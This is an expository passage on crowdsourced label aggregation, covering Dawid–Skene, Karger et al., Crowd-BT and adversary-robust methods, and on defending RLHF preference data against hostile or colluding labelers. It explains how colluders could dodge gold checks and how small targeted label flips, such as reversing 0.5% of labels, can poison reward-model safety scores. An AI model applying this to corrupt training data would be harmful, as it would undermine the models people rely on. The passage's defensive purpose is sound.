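Every ordinary item in the running example has labels from three labelers, so the requester can compare labelers without buying any trusted labels. If the labelers' errors are independent, the requester can work out from these comparisons how accurate each labeler is, except for one ambiguity that a few gold items can settle. If some labelers share their errors, the requester can mistake the worst labelers for the best.

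### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose labelers i and j answer two-way questions with accuracies p_i and p_j, and make mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate a_ij is p_i p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j). Rearranging gives

(2a_ij − 1) = (2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1).

If a labeler is right with probability p, their edge over guessing is 2p − 1. This is 1 for a labeler who is always right, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is always wrong. The agreement rate between two labelers gives only the product of their edges, but with a third labeler, the three pairwise agreement rates are enough to work out each labeler's edge.

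Suppose A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The products of their edges are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that include A and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves A's edge squared:

0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

A's edge is therefore 0.8, and A's accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C.

But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 produce the same agreement rates, because two people who both reverse all their answers still match as often as before. More data of the same kind would not help. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, proved that there is no such ambiguity if at least three labelers do better or worse than guessing and the average edge is positive.

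The requester can assume the second condition or check it with gold. Checking takes very little gold because there is only one question to settle, and it applies to the whole group. On five gold items, A will get at least three right more than 99% of the time if A's true accuracy is 0.9, and less than 1% of the time if it is 0.1.

### One thousand labelers

In the running example, the calculation for three labelers can't be applied directly, because any two labelers share only about one item on average. Each labeler's 475 ordinary items yield 950 comparisons, spread over 999 other labelers.

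The requester can instead compare each labeler with everyone else at once. If a labeler agrees with the rest of the crowd at rate a, the labeler's edge is 2a − 1 divided by the crowd's average edge, which can be calculated from the overall agreement rate. If labelers are right 84% of the time on average, a typical one will agree with the others on 73% of comparisons, and a guesser on 50%.

If errors are independent, this measures a labeler's accuracy with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, the same precision as 230 gold items would give. That is enough to detect a drop from 90% to 80%, which takes about 101 gold items, but not to catch someone who reverses 2% of their answers, which takes 3,200.

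These figures also assume that all items are equally hard. Suppose labelers are right 95% of the time on half the items and 65% on the other half, for an average of 80%. They will agree on 72.5% of items, from which the formula gives an accuracy of 84%. The estimate is too high because errors cluster on the hard items and so coincide more often, which raises agreement. The 84% calculated earlier from the agreement between OpenAI's researchers may be too high for the same reason.

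### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

Latent-truth estimation means inferring the true labels and each labeler's accuracy together. The standard method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to measure errors in patient records when nobody knew the patient's true condition.

They gave each labeler a confusion matrix instead of a single accuracy. The matrix has a row for each true label and a column for each answer, and each entry is the probability of that answer given that true label. If a labeler marks everything "safe", the rows for safe and harmful responses are both 100% "safe" and 0% "harmful". Identical rows mean that the labeler's answers carry no information about the true label, however accurate they are.

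The algorithm takes four steps:

1. For each item, estimate the probability of each true label from the share of votes. Two votes for "safe" and one for "harmful" give a one-third chance of harmful.
2. Using those probabilities, calculate every labeler's confusion matrix, and the share of items with each true label. An item with a one-third chance of being harmful counts as a third of a harmful item and two thirds of a safe one.
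3. Using the matrices, recalculate the probabilities for each item. For each possible truth, multiply its overall share by the probability that each labeler would have given the answer they gave, then scale the results to add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For example, suppose 10% of responses are harmful. Labeler A marks one response "harmful", while B and C mark it "safe". By the current matrices, A flags 90% of harmful responses and only 2% of safe ones. B and C each miss half of the harmful responses and correctly pass 95% of the safe ones. The two products are

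harmful: 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.0225
safe: 0.90 × 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0162.

The probability that the item is harmful is 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.0162), or 58%, so A's label outweighs those of B and C. A's "harmful" label is stronger evidence than their "safe" labels because A rarely raises a false alarm, while B and C miss many harmful items.

Each round makes the recorded answers at least as probable as before, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall, so the result can depend on where it starts. Starting from the votes also settles the ambiguity about direction, by assuming that the majority is usually right.

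The confusion matrices need a lot of data. If 5% of responses are harmful, a labeler in the running example sees about 24 harmful ordinary items, and the "harmful" row of their matrix is estimated from those alone. With four grades of harm instead of two, each labeler's matrix has 12 separate probabilities to estimate. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) calls this weakness with sparse answers the method's main drawback. Some later versions pool data from similar labelers. Others assume that a labeler is equally accurate whatever the true label, which leaves one number to estimate per labeler.

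Gold items are easy to add. The requester sets the probability of each known answer to 1 and never updates it, so these items pull the matrices toward the truth in every round.

### What the later methods guarantee

Dawid and Skene called their procedure "slow but sure", though nobody could say in advance how accurate its labels would be. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) introduced a method with a proven limit on its error.

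The algorithm codes the two answers as +1 and −1 and gives each labeler a starting weight. For each item, it multiplies each answer by the labeler's weight and adds up the results. It then gives each labeler a new weight based on how well their answers match the totals, and repeats. It leaves a labeler's own answer out of the total used to judge that answer, so labelers don't get credit for agreeing with themselves.

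The guarantee depends on q, the average of the labelers' squared edges. If half the labelers are always right and half guess, q is 0.5. To get the error rate below ε, the requester needs a number of labels per item that grows in proportion to

(1/q) × ln(1/ε).

Majority voting can need a number of labels that grows with 1/q² instead. If q fell from 0.5 to 0.05, Karger and colleagues' method would need about ten times as many labels, and majority voting up to a hundred times as many. They also proved that no method can improve on theirs by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even one that chooses each question after seeing earlier answers. That result assumes the requester can't rehire labelers it has found to be good, but a company with a regular workforce can.

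The constant is so large that, with q at 0.5, the formula in their proof requires about 340 labels per item to guarantee 99% accuracy. Real performance should be much better, but having only three labels per item still limits accuracy. In the crowd of half experts and half guessers, majority voting would get 16% of items wrong. A requester who knew exactly who was guessing would still get 6% wrong, because all three labels on an eighth of the items would come from guessers.

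There is also a threshold below which the comparisons are too sparse to be useful. If each item gets ℓ labels and each labeler answers r items, the method needs

(ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² > 1.

Below this threshold, Karger and colleagues found that repeating the steps made the results worse, and that no method they tried beat majority voting. In a test on Mechanical Turk, 28 people judged which of two colors was closer to a third. The formula predicted that the method would overtake majority voting at about five labels per item, but it did so at about eight. The running example is far above the threshold because each labeler answers so many items.

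Spectral methods look for the main pattern in a table of how labelers' answers match. In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) used one to find a good starting point for Dawid and Skene's algorithm. They divide the labelers into three groups and average the answers within each, and the groups play the roles of A, B and C. They proved that, with enough labelers and items, a single round of the algorithm from this start gives every item the right label with high probability. *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* (2016) showed that with one such round, errors also fall at the fastest possible rate.

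Bonald and Combes returned to the three-labeler formula. For each labeler, their method picks the two others whose answers are most strongly related to each other and uses the formula to calculate the size of that labeler's edge. It determines separately whether each edge is positive or negative.

One test used a simulated crowd of 50 in which two people were right 95% of the time, two were wrong 95% of the time, and the other 46 were barely better than guessing. Majority voting got 47% of items wrong, Zhang and colleagues' method got 40% wrong, and Bonald and Combes's got 19% wrong. Perfect knowledge of the labelers would have given 18%. The two people who are nearly always wrong are as useful as the two who are nearly always right, once the requester knows to reverse their answers. Without gold items, the requester can tell the two pairs apart only because the other 46 are right slightly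 more often than chance, whereas a handful of gold items would show the difference immediately.

### Preferences between responses

The same idea works for paired comparisons. Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, adds a reliability η for each labeler to the Bradley–Terry formula. If P is the probability that the standard formula gives for response A beating B, a labeler with reliability η picks A with probability

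ηP + (1 − η)(1 − P).

A labeler with an η of 1 follows the standard formula, one with 0.5 picks at random, and one with 0 prefers the response with the lower score. When P, the formula's probability of picking A, is 0.73, a labeler with an η of 0.9 picks A 68% of the time. The method estimates the scores and each labeler's η together.

With few comparisons, a response that wins every time would get an infinite score. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) explains that Chen and colleagues prevent this by adding an imaginary response, which an imaginary perfect labeler judges to win once and lose once against each real response. This doesn't determine which end of the scale is better, though, because the formula fits the data equally well if every score changes sign and every real labeler's η becomes 1 − η.

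Crowd-BT suits jobs where the same item appears in many comparisons, such as ranking documents. In preference data, a response often appears in just one pair, so three votes are the only evidence about it. A requester could address this by estimating the labelers' reliabilities while training the reward model, since the model applies what it learns about one response to similar ones. But if most labelers favor longer responses, the reward model will learn to score those higher, and labelers who judge by content will look unreliable. The 100 labelers from the earlier example who prefer short answers would also lose influence, because disagreement alone doesn't distinguish a minority taste from poor work.

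Researchers still build on this approach. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) combines ratings of labeler quality with a faster way to fit the model, and *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses Crowd-BT as one of its baselines.

### Does it beat a majority vote?

When its assumptions hold, Dawid and Skene's method is more accurate than majority voting. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 labelers of widely varying skill, each answering a fifth of 1,000 questions. Majority voting got 18.9% of the answers wrong, and Dawid and Skene's got 7.7% wrong.

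They also tried five sets of real labels with known answers. The table shows the percentage of items that each method got wrong.

| Task | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene, starting from votes | Dawid–Skene, spectral start | Karger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 39 | 24.1 | 11.1 | 10.1 | 11.1 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 10 | 10.3 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 39.8 |
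| Document quality | 4.6 | 34.9 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 52.0 |
| Dog breeds | 9.1 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 16.9 | 31.7 |
| Relevance of search results | 5.8 | 26.9 | 15.7 | 15.9 | 42.9 |

Dawid and Skene's method beat majority voting on all five datasets. The spectral start barely changed accuracy, so its main benefit is the proof it makes possible. Karger and colleagues' method did worse than majority voting on four of the five, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to idealized assumptions that real data don't meet.

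Bonald and Combes got less encouraging results on six datasets, four of them also in the table. They first removed every labeler with fewer than ten labels, because otherwise none of the advanced methods consistently matched majority voting. Even then, no method clearly beat majority voting except on the bird and search tasks. On the sentence task, majority voting got 10% wrong, Bonald and Combes's own method 38%, and one spectral method 89%. The spectral method had apparently got the two labels backwards, since reversing all its answers would have left only 11% wrong.

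The two papers report different error rates even for the same method on the same data. On the bird task, Dawid and Skene's algorithm with a spectral start got 10% wrong in one paper and 28% in the other. Bonald and Combes may have used the simpler version, with one accuracy per labeler, which would miss people who tend to err in one direction. A requester can't tell from the agreement data alone which version is more accurate, so a sample of trusted labels is worth buying before replacing the majority vote.

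None of these tasks is a preference judgement. The document task comes closest to the running example's three labels, and the improvement there was about five percentage points.

### Panels of AI judges

Latent-truth estimation is now a common way to combine AI labelers' verdicts. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses it to rank verdicts by how likely they are to be wrong, so that a requester could send the riskiest to people. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) looks at whether a requester should weight all the AI judges by reliability or drop the less accurate ones first.

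The results are mixed. When Kohli applied Dawid and Skene's algorithm to the panel of nine models described earlier, it got 70.7% of one set of reasoning questions right, and a majority vote got 72.0%. On another set, the algorithm scored 89.5% and the majority vote 88.7%. On preference pairs, both scored 92.7%, while nine equally accurate judges with independent errors would have reached 99.5%. The algorithm recovered no more than about a tenth of the accuracy lost to shared errors on any of the four datasets.

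Asking one model several times doesn't help either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlations between repeated answers to the same item for every model and prompt it examined. A standard method that treats the repeats as independent gives biased and overconfident results.

Dawid and Skene's method also has a problem when judges give scores, because it sorts items into a few classes, while quality often varies continuously. According to *AGORA* (2026), this mismatch causes an error that more data cannot remove, so the method can stay less accurate than a plain average of the judges' scores.

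Some projects add gold items. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined the labels of two AI classifiers and used 400 human-labeled items to set the starting values. The gold items were essential because agreement between two labelers determines only the product of their edges. But later rounds could drift away from the starting values, so keeping the 400 human labels fixed throughout would have been safer.

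### When labelers copy each other

Suppose labelers B and C always give the same answer and are right 70% of the time. Labeler A works independently and is right 90% of the time. B and C agree on every item. A agrees with each of them on

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

of items. The products of edges are therefore 1 for B and C, and 0.32 for A with either of them. The three-labeler formula then gives

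B's edge squared = 1 × 0.32 / 0.32 = 1
A's edge squared = 0.32 × 0.32 / 1 = 0.1024.

The two copiers, B and C, each have an estimated edge of 1 and an estimated accuracy of 100%, while A's estimates are 0.32 and 66%. A vote weighted by these scores would always follow the copiers, who are actually right 70% of the time, even though A is right 90% of the time.

Two AI models that make the same errors have the same effect, whether or not anyone intended it. If they share only some of their errors, the effect is smaller. Suppose one person and two models are each right 84% of the time, and the models' errors have a correlation of 0.44, the average on Kohli's preference pairs. The formula then estimates accuracy at 92% for each model and 78% for the person.

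With only three labelers, the mistake can't be detected from the data, because the wrong accuracies reproduce all three agreement rates exactly. A fourth labeler makes a check possible. If all four are independent, multiplying the edge products for A–B and C–D gives the same result as multiplying those for B–C and A–D, since both contain each labeler's edge once. Suppose D is independent and right 80% of the time. The first result is 0.32 × 0.24, or about 0.077, and the second is 1 × 0.48, or 0.48. Because the results differ, some of the labelers' errors must be related.

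But the check doesn't show which labelers tend to make the same mistakes. The data fit the true explanation, that B and C are copying. They fit equally well if B and C are perfect, while A and D are right 66% and 62% of the time and tend to make the same mistakes. A requester who believed the second explanation would dismiss A and D, the two honest labelers, for collusion.

Random assignment makes copying less effective in a large crowd. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 labelers always give the same answer as one another and are right 70% of the time, while the other 900 work independently and are right 84% of the time. Only about a tenth of a colluder's comparisons would be with another colluder. The simple comparison with the whole crowd would score the colluders at 76%, which is too high but still below the others' score of just under 84%. The two groups would get the same score if there were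 just over 200 colluders, and with more than that the colluders would score higher.

A more complicated model can allow for shared errors. *CARE* (2026) includes hidden factors that influence several judges at once, such as a preference for long answers, and shows that leaving them out gives the judges the wrong weights. Kohli cites an error reduction of up to 25% for this method but expects it to face the same basic limit, because errors are nearly as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) accounts for another source of shared error, differences in item difficulty, and finds that Dawid and Skene's model cannot reproduce the patterns in real ratings without such a change.

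### What gold adds

A few gold items can settle both ambiguities. If B and C were perfect, they would never miss a gold item, whereas at 70% accuracy each would have a 96% chance of missing at least one of nine. The five gold items from the first example are enough to settle the direction, but groups that share no items, such as the Icelandic and Spanish readers, each need their own gold items.

Detecting an error that most of the crowd shares takes more gold, because the requester has to sample items instead of labelers. The best items to sample are those on which all three labelers agree. If each labeler erred independently 16% of the time, only about 0.7% of unanimous answers would be wrong. Suppose experts relabel 100 randomly chosen unanimous items, and the requester treats three or more mistakes as a sign of shared error. This test would detect a 5% error rate among unanimous answers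 about 88% of the time, and would raise a false alarm about 3% of the time if errors were independent.

The requester can also test the model's predictions on gold items. If agreement implies that the crowd is right 84% of the time, the crowd should score close to 84% on gold. With 300 distinct gold items, the margin of error is about four percentage points, even if all the labelers tend to miss the same ones. A score of 75% would mean that the model is wrong and the requester should stop using its weights. This inexpensive check guards against the kind of wrong assumption that spoiled the joint estimate in the earlier simulation.

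Both tests need items as hard as the ordinary work. If the better response is obvious, the crowd may score well above 84%, and a shared habit of choosing the longer of two close responses will not show up.

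## How few trusted labels suffice if most labelers are hostile?

In the simplest case, a few dozen trusted labels are enough even if most labelers are hostile, and that number doesn't have to grow with the number of labelers. Checking labelers one by one takes far more trusted labels: 6,667 to audit 20 answers from each of 1,000 labelers, and ten times as many for 10,000 labelers. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proves that the requester can avoid this growth even if hostile labelers can do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how the honest ones behave. But the guarantee requires far more labels on each item than requesters buy.

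### One true story and several false ones

Suppose only 200 of the 1,000 labelers are honest. The other 800 split into four groups of 200, and each group secretly agrees on its own made-up answer key. Members follow their group's key but make occasional mistakes, as honest people do. The requester has five groups of the same size, each internally consistent, and can't tell from the labels which one is honest.

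If a share α of the labelers is reliable, a false group has to be about as large to be as believable, so there can be at most 1/α groups, or five in this case. The requester can label some random items and see which group's answers match best. If the honest group's combined answers are right on 90% of items and each false group's are right on 50%, 20 trusted labels will identify the honest group about 99% of the time. Choosing among 100 groups would take only about 34, because the number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups.

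If all 800 hostile labelers shared the same false answer key, they would hold the majority on about 90% of items with three labels each. Majority voting would adopt the false answers on those items, and so could Dawid and Skene's algorithm, which starts from the votes. The other 200 labelers would still agree more often with the trusted labels.

### Finding the groups

The hard part is sorting labelers into groups, because two labelers in the running example have labeled only about one item in common. Steinhardt and colleagues solve this by analyzing the whole table of labelers and items at once, even though most of it is blank.

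In their set-up, labelers rate each item's quality from 0 to 1, and the requester wants to find the best share β of the items. This also covers preference labels if a rating of 1 means that the left-hand response is better. With random positions, β is then about one half. The method has five steps:

1. Assign items to labelers at random and collect their ratings.
2. Fill in the table, by estimating which items each labeler would put in the top share β if they rated everything.
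3. After the labelers have finished, have the requester rate some random items.
4. Score every labeler's filled-in row against the requester's ratings, and keep the best-scoring share α of the rows.
5. Average those rows and turn the result into a list of chosen items.

For step 2, let A_ij be the rating that labeler i gave item j, or 0 if there is none, and let M_ij be how strongly the filled-in table counts item j among labeler i's top items. With n labelers and m items, the computer chooses M to

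maximize the sum of A_ij × M_ij,

with every M_ij between 0 and 1, every row adding up to at most βm, and

‖M‖* ≤ (2/(αε)) × √(αβnm).

Here ε is the error the requester will tolerate, and ‖M‖* is the nuclear norm, which stays small when the rows repeat a few patterns. Honest labelers roughly agree, so their rows are nearly identical and add little to the norm. The factor 1/α leaves room in the limit for the false groups, because the computer can't yet determine which group to keep. The remaining factor of 2/ε limits the adversaries' influence in the proof, and Steinhardt and colleagues are unsure whether that factor is necessary.

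The limit on each row stops a different attack. Without this limit, if only 10% of items are good, a spammer who gives top ratings to a random half of all items would have more influence than an honest labeler.

Step 4 reduces the number of trusted labels the requester needs. If the requester rates 200 random items, the average labeler will have rated only 0.6 of them, far too few to judge anyone. But each filled-in row contains a prediction for each of the 200, so the requester can test labelers on items they never rated.

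### What the guarantee costs

Steinhardt and colleagues proved that, with 99% probability, the chosen items are on average at most ε worse than the best ones if the requester's own ratings number at least a constant times

log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²)

and each labeler's ratings number at least a constant times

(1/(βα³ε⁴)) × (m/n).

The second formula is easier to read as labels per item, because multiplying it by n/m leaves 1/(βα³ε⁴). For preference labels, when β is one half, ε is roughly the share of pairs that end up with the wrong label. The table leaves out the constants and the logarithm.

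| Reliable labelers | Wrong labels tolerated | Trusted labels | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 200 | 39,000 |
| 40% | 10% | 200 | 310,000 |
| 20% | 10% | 200 | 2.5 million |
| 40% | 20% | 50 | 20,000 |
| 40% | 5% | 800 | 5 million |

If the share of reliable labelers halves, each item needs eight times as many labels, but the number of trusted labels needed hardly changes. Halving the tolerated error requires four times as many trusted labels and 16 times as many labels per item.

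These figures show how the required numbers of labels scale, but they are useless for planning how many to collect. The logarithm alone raises the 200 trusted labels in the second row to about 780. One step of the proof also contains a constant of 192, which would raise the number to around 240,000, more than the 158,000 ordinary items in the job. The theorem would also require more than 1,000 labels per item, which 1,000 labelers can't provide, so it guarantees nothing for the running example.

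Steinhardt and colleagues say their proof probably requires more labels than the algorithm needs. They hope that roughly log(1/α)/(min(α, β)ε²) would be enough when there are as many items as labelers. That would be about 230 labels per item in the second row, still far above three. There is less room to reduce the number of trusted ratings the requester must supply. If α is no larger than β, any method needs at least on the order of 1/(βε²) of them.

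The algorithm also needs a value for α, which the requester has to guess. If the guess is too high, step 4 has to keep some hostile rows to reach the required number.

### From labels to data of any kind

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016), by the same three researchers, applies the idea more widely and splits the problem into two parts. "List-decodable learning" uses the untrusted data to produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. "Semi-verified learning" then uses a small set of verified data to pick the right answer from the list. Choosing among m answers takes on the order of log m verified examples.

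False data can add wrong answers to the list, but it can't easily keep the true one off. If it resembles the honest data, it shifts the answer only slightly, and if it looks very different, it forms a separate cluster. For estimating an average, a list of about 1/α answers is enough, where α is the fraction of the data that is honest. If at least 51% is honest, one answer is enough.

The true answer on the list may still be rough. When estimating an average, their guaranteed error is proportional to

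σ × √(log(2/α)/α),

where σ measures the spread of the honest data, and collecting more data of the same quality doesn't reduce it. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms could produce only low-accuracy lists, so an answer chosen with verified data had a large error too.

This theory gives only a weak guarantee for reward models. Charikar and colleagues considered a simple classifier trained with logistic loss, the same loss that trains a Bradley–Terry reward model. Their bound allows the classifier's loss to exceed the best classifier's by about 1/√α, which is 1.6 if 40% of the data is honest. A reward model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of only 0.69, so the bound, which they call "essentially vacuous", permits a model that has learned nothing.

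Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, asked how small the honest share can be. If each honest labeler answers r random two-way questions and gets each one wrong with probability p, recovering nearly all the true answers is possible when

α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r.

If each labeler answers ten questions and honest labelers make no mistakes, one honest labeler in 1,024 is enough. At the 16% honest error rate used earlier, it takes one in 179. This works because ten two-way questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. If more than 1/1,024 of labelers give the true set, the requester can rule out any set that turns up less often than that. Doing this for every group of ten questions leaves only a few overall answer keys, and the requester uses trusted labels to choose among them.

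But the number of labelers has to exceed the number of items raised to the power r, where r is the number of questions per labeler. With 158,000 items, even two questions per labeler would take 25 billion labelers. The number of trusted labels doesn't depend on the number of items, but it can still be very large. To get 90% of the answers right with ten questions per labeler, Meister and Valiant's fast algorithm would need over ten million trusted labels, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A much slower method needs a few hundred, ignoring constant factors.

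### Methods that rely on an honest majority

A requester who can assume that most labelers are honest may not need trusted labels. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) describes a method that penalizes labelers for unusual answers and removes those with the highest penalties.

Their "soft" penalty applies only to items on which labelers disagree. On each one, a labeler's penalty is 1 divided by the number of labelers who gave the same answer, and the labeler's score is the average of these penalties. On a two-to-one split, the lone dissenter gets 1 and the other two get 0.5 each. In the running example, a labeler working with two honest labelers would average 0.67 if honest, 0.79 if guessing and 0.86 if always wrong.

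A few colluders can defeat this penalty method if they choose their own items. Suppose 300 honest labelers cover 1,000 items, with three honest labels on each, and four liars give the wrong answer on all 1,000. If the honest labelers make no mistakes, each honest labeler gets a penalty of 1/3 per item and each liar gets 1/4. The requester would remove honest labelers first, although liars make up just over 1% of all labelers. Majority voting would also get every item wrong.

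The "hard" penalty fixes this case. For each disputed item, it penalizes one labeler on each side, spreads these penalties as evenly as possible, and adds them up without averaging. The four liars share 1,000 penalties, or 250 each, while 300 honest labelers share the other 1,000 and get three or four each. Random assignment also blocks the attack, because no labeler can then answer every item.

Jagabathula and colleagues tested both penalties on five public datasets with 66 to 386 labelers each, removing up to ten labelers from each dataset. They report that accuracy improved by 9.8% on average across six ways of combining labels. Most of the gain came from two methods that had done badly on some datasets. The hard penalty raised the accuracy of Karger and colleagues' method from 61% to 79% and that of majority voting from 78.8% to 81.7%. The soft penalty raised majority voting's accuracy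 by only 0.3 points.

Even these gains are somewhat overstated, because Jagabathula and colleagues reported results for the number of removals that gave the best accuracy on each dataset. A requester couldn't identify that number without trusted labels. The people removed also seem to have been careless or unskilled. Some gave nearly everything the same label, and others' answers had no relation to the truth. So the results don't show that the penalties would work on saboteurs.

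Jagabathula and colleagues proved a limit on every method that uses only the labelers' answers. A group of k adversaries can make themselves indistinguishable from k honest labelers by reversing those labelers' answers. With one honest labeler and one adversary who reverses every answer, a requester can only guess which is which, but one trusted label would identify the honest one.

Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, allow almost half the crowd to collude perfectly. Their method extends the agreement formula from the previous section. If labelers j and k have error rates e_j and e_k, they agree with probability

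1 − e_j − e_k + 2e_j e_k + 2c_jk,

where c_jk measures how far their errors go together and is zero if they err independently. The method looks for error rates and values of c that reproduce the observed agreement. It requires at least n/2 + 2 of the n labelers to be better than chance, equally accurate on every item and independent of everyone else. For 1,000 labelers that means 502. For the four labelers in the earlier copying example it means all four, so the method couldn't have solved that puzzle.

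The extra two labelers matter because any two sets of n/2 + 2 people share at least four members, and the three-labeler formula gives those members the same accuracies whichever set is honest. With exactly half the crowd honest, Kleindessner and Awasthi constructed a case with two opposite solutions, in which either half could be the honest one.

Their guarantee also needs a lot of data. The error in a labeler's estimated accuracy scales with the fourth root of the error in the agreement rates, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of shared items. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes 256 times as many shared items.

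A method can tolerate more adversaries if it assumes they know less. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) assumes that adversaries see the items but not the honest labelers' answers. Its method can then work, in principle, even if all but K² of the labelers are adversaries, where K is the number of possible answers. With two possible answers, that would be 996 of the 1,000 labelers, though according to the paper the real number depends on what other information the method uses.

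### Recent work on preference learning

Newer methods for preference data mostly estimate each labeler's reliability during training. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) alternates between estimating labelers' reliabilities and the true preferences, then uses the reliabilities to weight the training of a language model. It assumes every pair has a true preference. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) also learns rewards and labelers' reliability together.

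In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini and Abdolali (2026) train one reward model and a trust value for each labeler, so the model can follow a labeler, ignore them or reverse their answers. In simulated robot-control tasks, this method recovered good behavior where giving every labeler equal weight failed. But as with Crowd-BT, the labels alone can't show which end of the scale is better.

Labelers may also be dishonest without being hostile. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers people who misreport their preferences to pull the final model toward their own views. It contrasts them with the adversaries in earlier work, who manipulate a fixed fraction of the data.

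### Do feedback data meet the conditions?

All these methods need labelers to answer many of the same items, and with three labels per item they share few. The requester could form groups of ten labelers and give everyone in a group the same 475 ordinary items, but the workforce would then cover only 47,500 items instead of 158,000. Kleindessner and Awasthi's condition also requires at least seven honest labelers in every group of ten. If 10% of the workforce is hostile, about 99% of random groups meet this condition, but if 40% is hostile, only 38% do.

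Giving everyone the same small set of items would be cheaper, but colluders could recognize those items by their high exposure.

Reliable labelers also have to agree roughly with the requester. Steinhardt and colleagues let them be harsher or more lenient than the requester, as long as they see a clear difference in quality where the requester does. They can also make many mistakes, but if they are right only 60% of the time, the guaranteed error rises to 6ε. Bringing it back down to ε would take 36 times as many trusted labels and about 1,300 times as many labels per item.

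Their mistakes must be independent as well, which is doubtful when honest people share a liking for long answers or consult the same chatbot.

A harder problem is that "reliable" here means "like the requester". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that preferences vary with culture and expertise, so an honest workforce may contain several self-consistent groups. A requester who favors thorough answers would reject one such group, the 100 labelers who prefer short answers, along with the saboteurs. Meister and Valiant see this as a useful feature. They suggest hiring a few students to rate random products, then using their ratings to recover students' preferences from a survey that never recorded who was a student. A requester could do the same for any group whose preferences it wants, but it has to choose the group.

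The trusted items must be a random sample, and the requester should label them after the labelers have finished. Otherwise, colluders who know which items are trusted can label those correctly and give their agreed false answers on the rest.

In Steinhardt and colleagues' theory, trusted labels don't have to be as reliable as ordinary gold. The requester's ratings can be noisy, provided they are right on average. The requester can therefore use one expert's opinion on a close pair and keep pairs on which experts disagree. Each trusted item then takes one expert label instead of about five.

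Of the theorem's conditions, feedback data are least likely to meet the one on ε, which limits only the average error. With a few trusted labels, it is much easier to catch 800 people who lie about everything than a handful who lie about one thing. A false answer key that differs from the truth on only 0.5% of items is well within a 10% tolerance, yet reversing 0.5% of the labels was enough to damage the safety scores in Shi and colleagues' experiment. Two hundred random trusted labels would miss all the targeted items 37% of the time. Lowering ε to 0.5% raises the requirement to 80,000 trusted labels, half the items in the job, even without the logarithm and the constants.

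## How should feedback data be defended against adversarial labelers?

A requester who can't afford 80,000 trusted labels can build a reasonable defense with about 13,000. The plan below tests every labeler lightly and saves most of the experts' time for suspicious labelers and for the labels that could do the most damage.

### A budget in five stages

Each of the 1,000 labelers starts with an entry test of 20 gold items from a pool of 100. If labelers fail at seven or more misses, the test rejects 94% of people who click at random and 3% of honest labelers with the 16% error rate used earlier. A usable gold item takes about five expert labels, so the pool takes about 500. Each item appears 200 times, so the answers will probably leak. Passing is also weak evidence of how carefully someone will work afterwards.

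The requester therefore hides another ten gold items among each labeler's 500 items. A pool of 500 gold items, each retired after 20 showings, requires 2,500 expert labels. Ten items are too few to justify a dismissal, so the requester treats a labeler who misses four or more only as a suspect. Suppose 50 labelers answered the entry test carefully and then clicked at random. The hidden items would flag about 41 of them, along with about 58 of the 950 honest labelers.

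Experts then relabel ordinary items from the suspects' work. An honest labeler should agree with a single expert on about 73% of items, and a guesser on 50%. If Wald's stopping rule is set to catch 90% of guessers and wrongly dismiss 0.1% of honest suspects, the requester needs about 25 items to clear an honest suspect and 50 to dismiss a guesser. The total is about 3,500 expert labels. The requester would dismiss about 37 of the 41 guessers and probably none of the honest suspects.

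Once all the labels are in, one expert relabels each of 2,000 random items. This audit is meant to catch labelers who passed the hidden gold items by recognizing them. Suppose 100 colluders answer the gold items honestly and everything else wrongly. The expert would disagree with the majority vote on about 25% of the audited items, compared with 21% if everyone were honest, a difference too large to be chance. About six of each labeler's answers fall in the audit. Flagging anyone who disagrees with the expert on at least five of the six would catch 75% of the colluders and wrongly flag 0.7% of the honest labelers.

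The audit can't distinguish lies about a narrow subject from honest disagreements. If false labels determine the outcome for 0.5% of the items, the audit will include about ten of those items, along with more than 400 honest disagreements.

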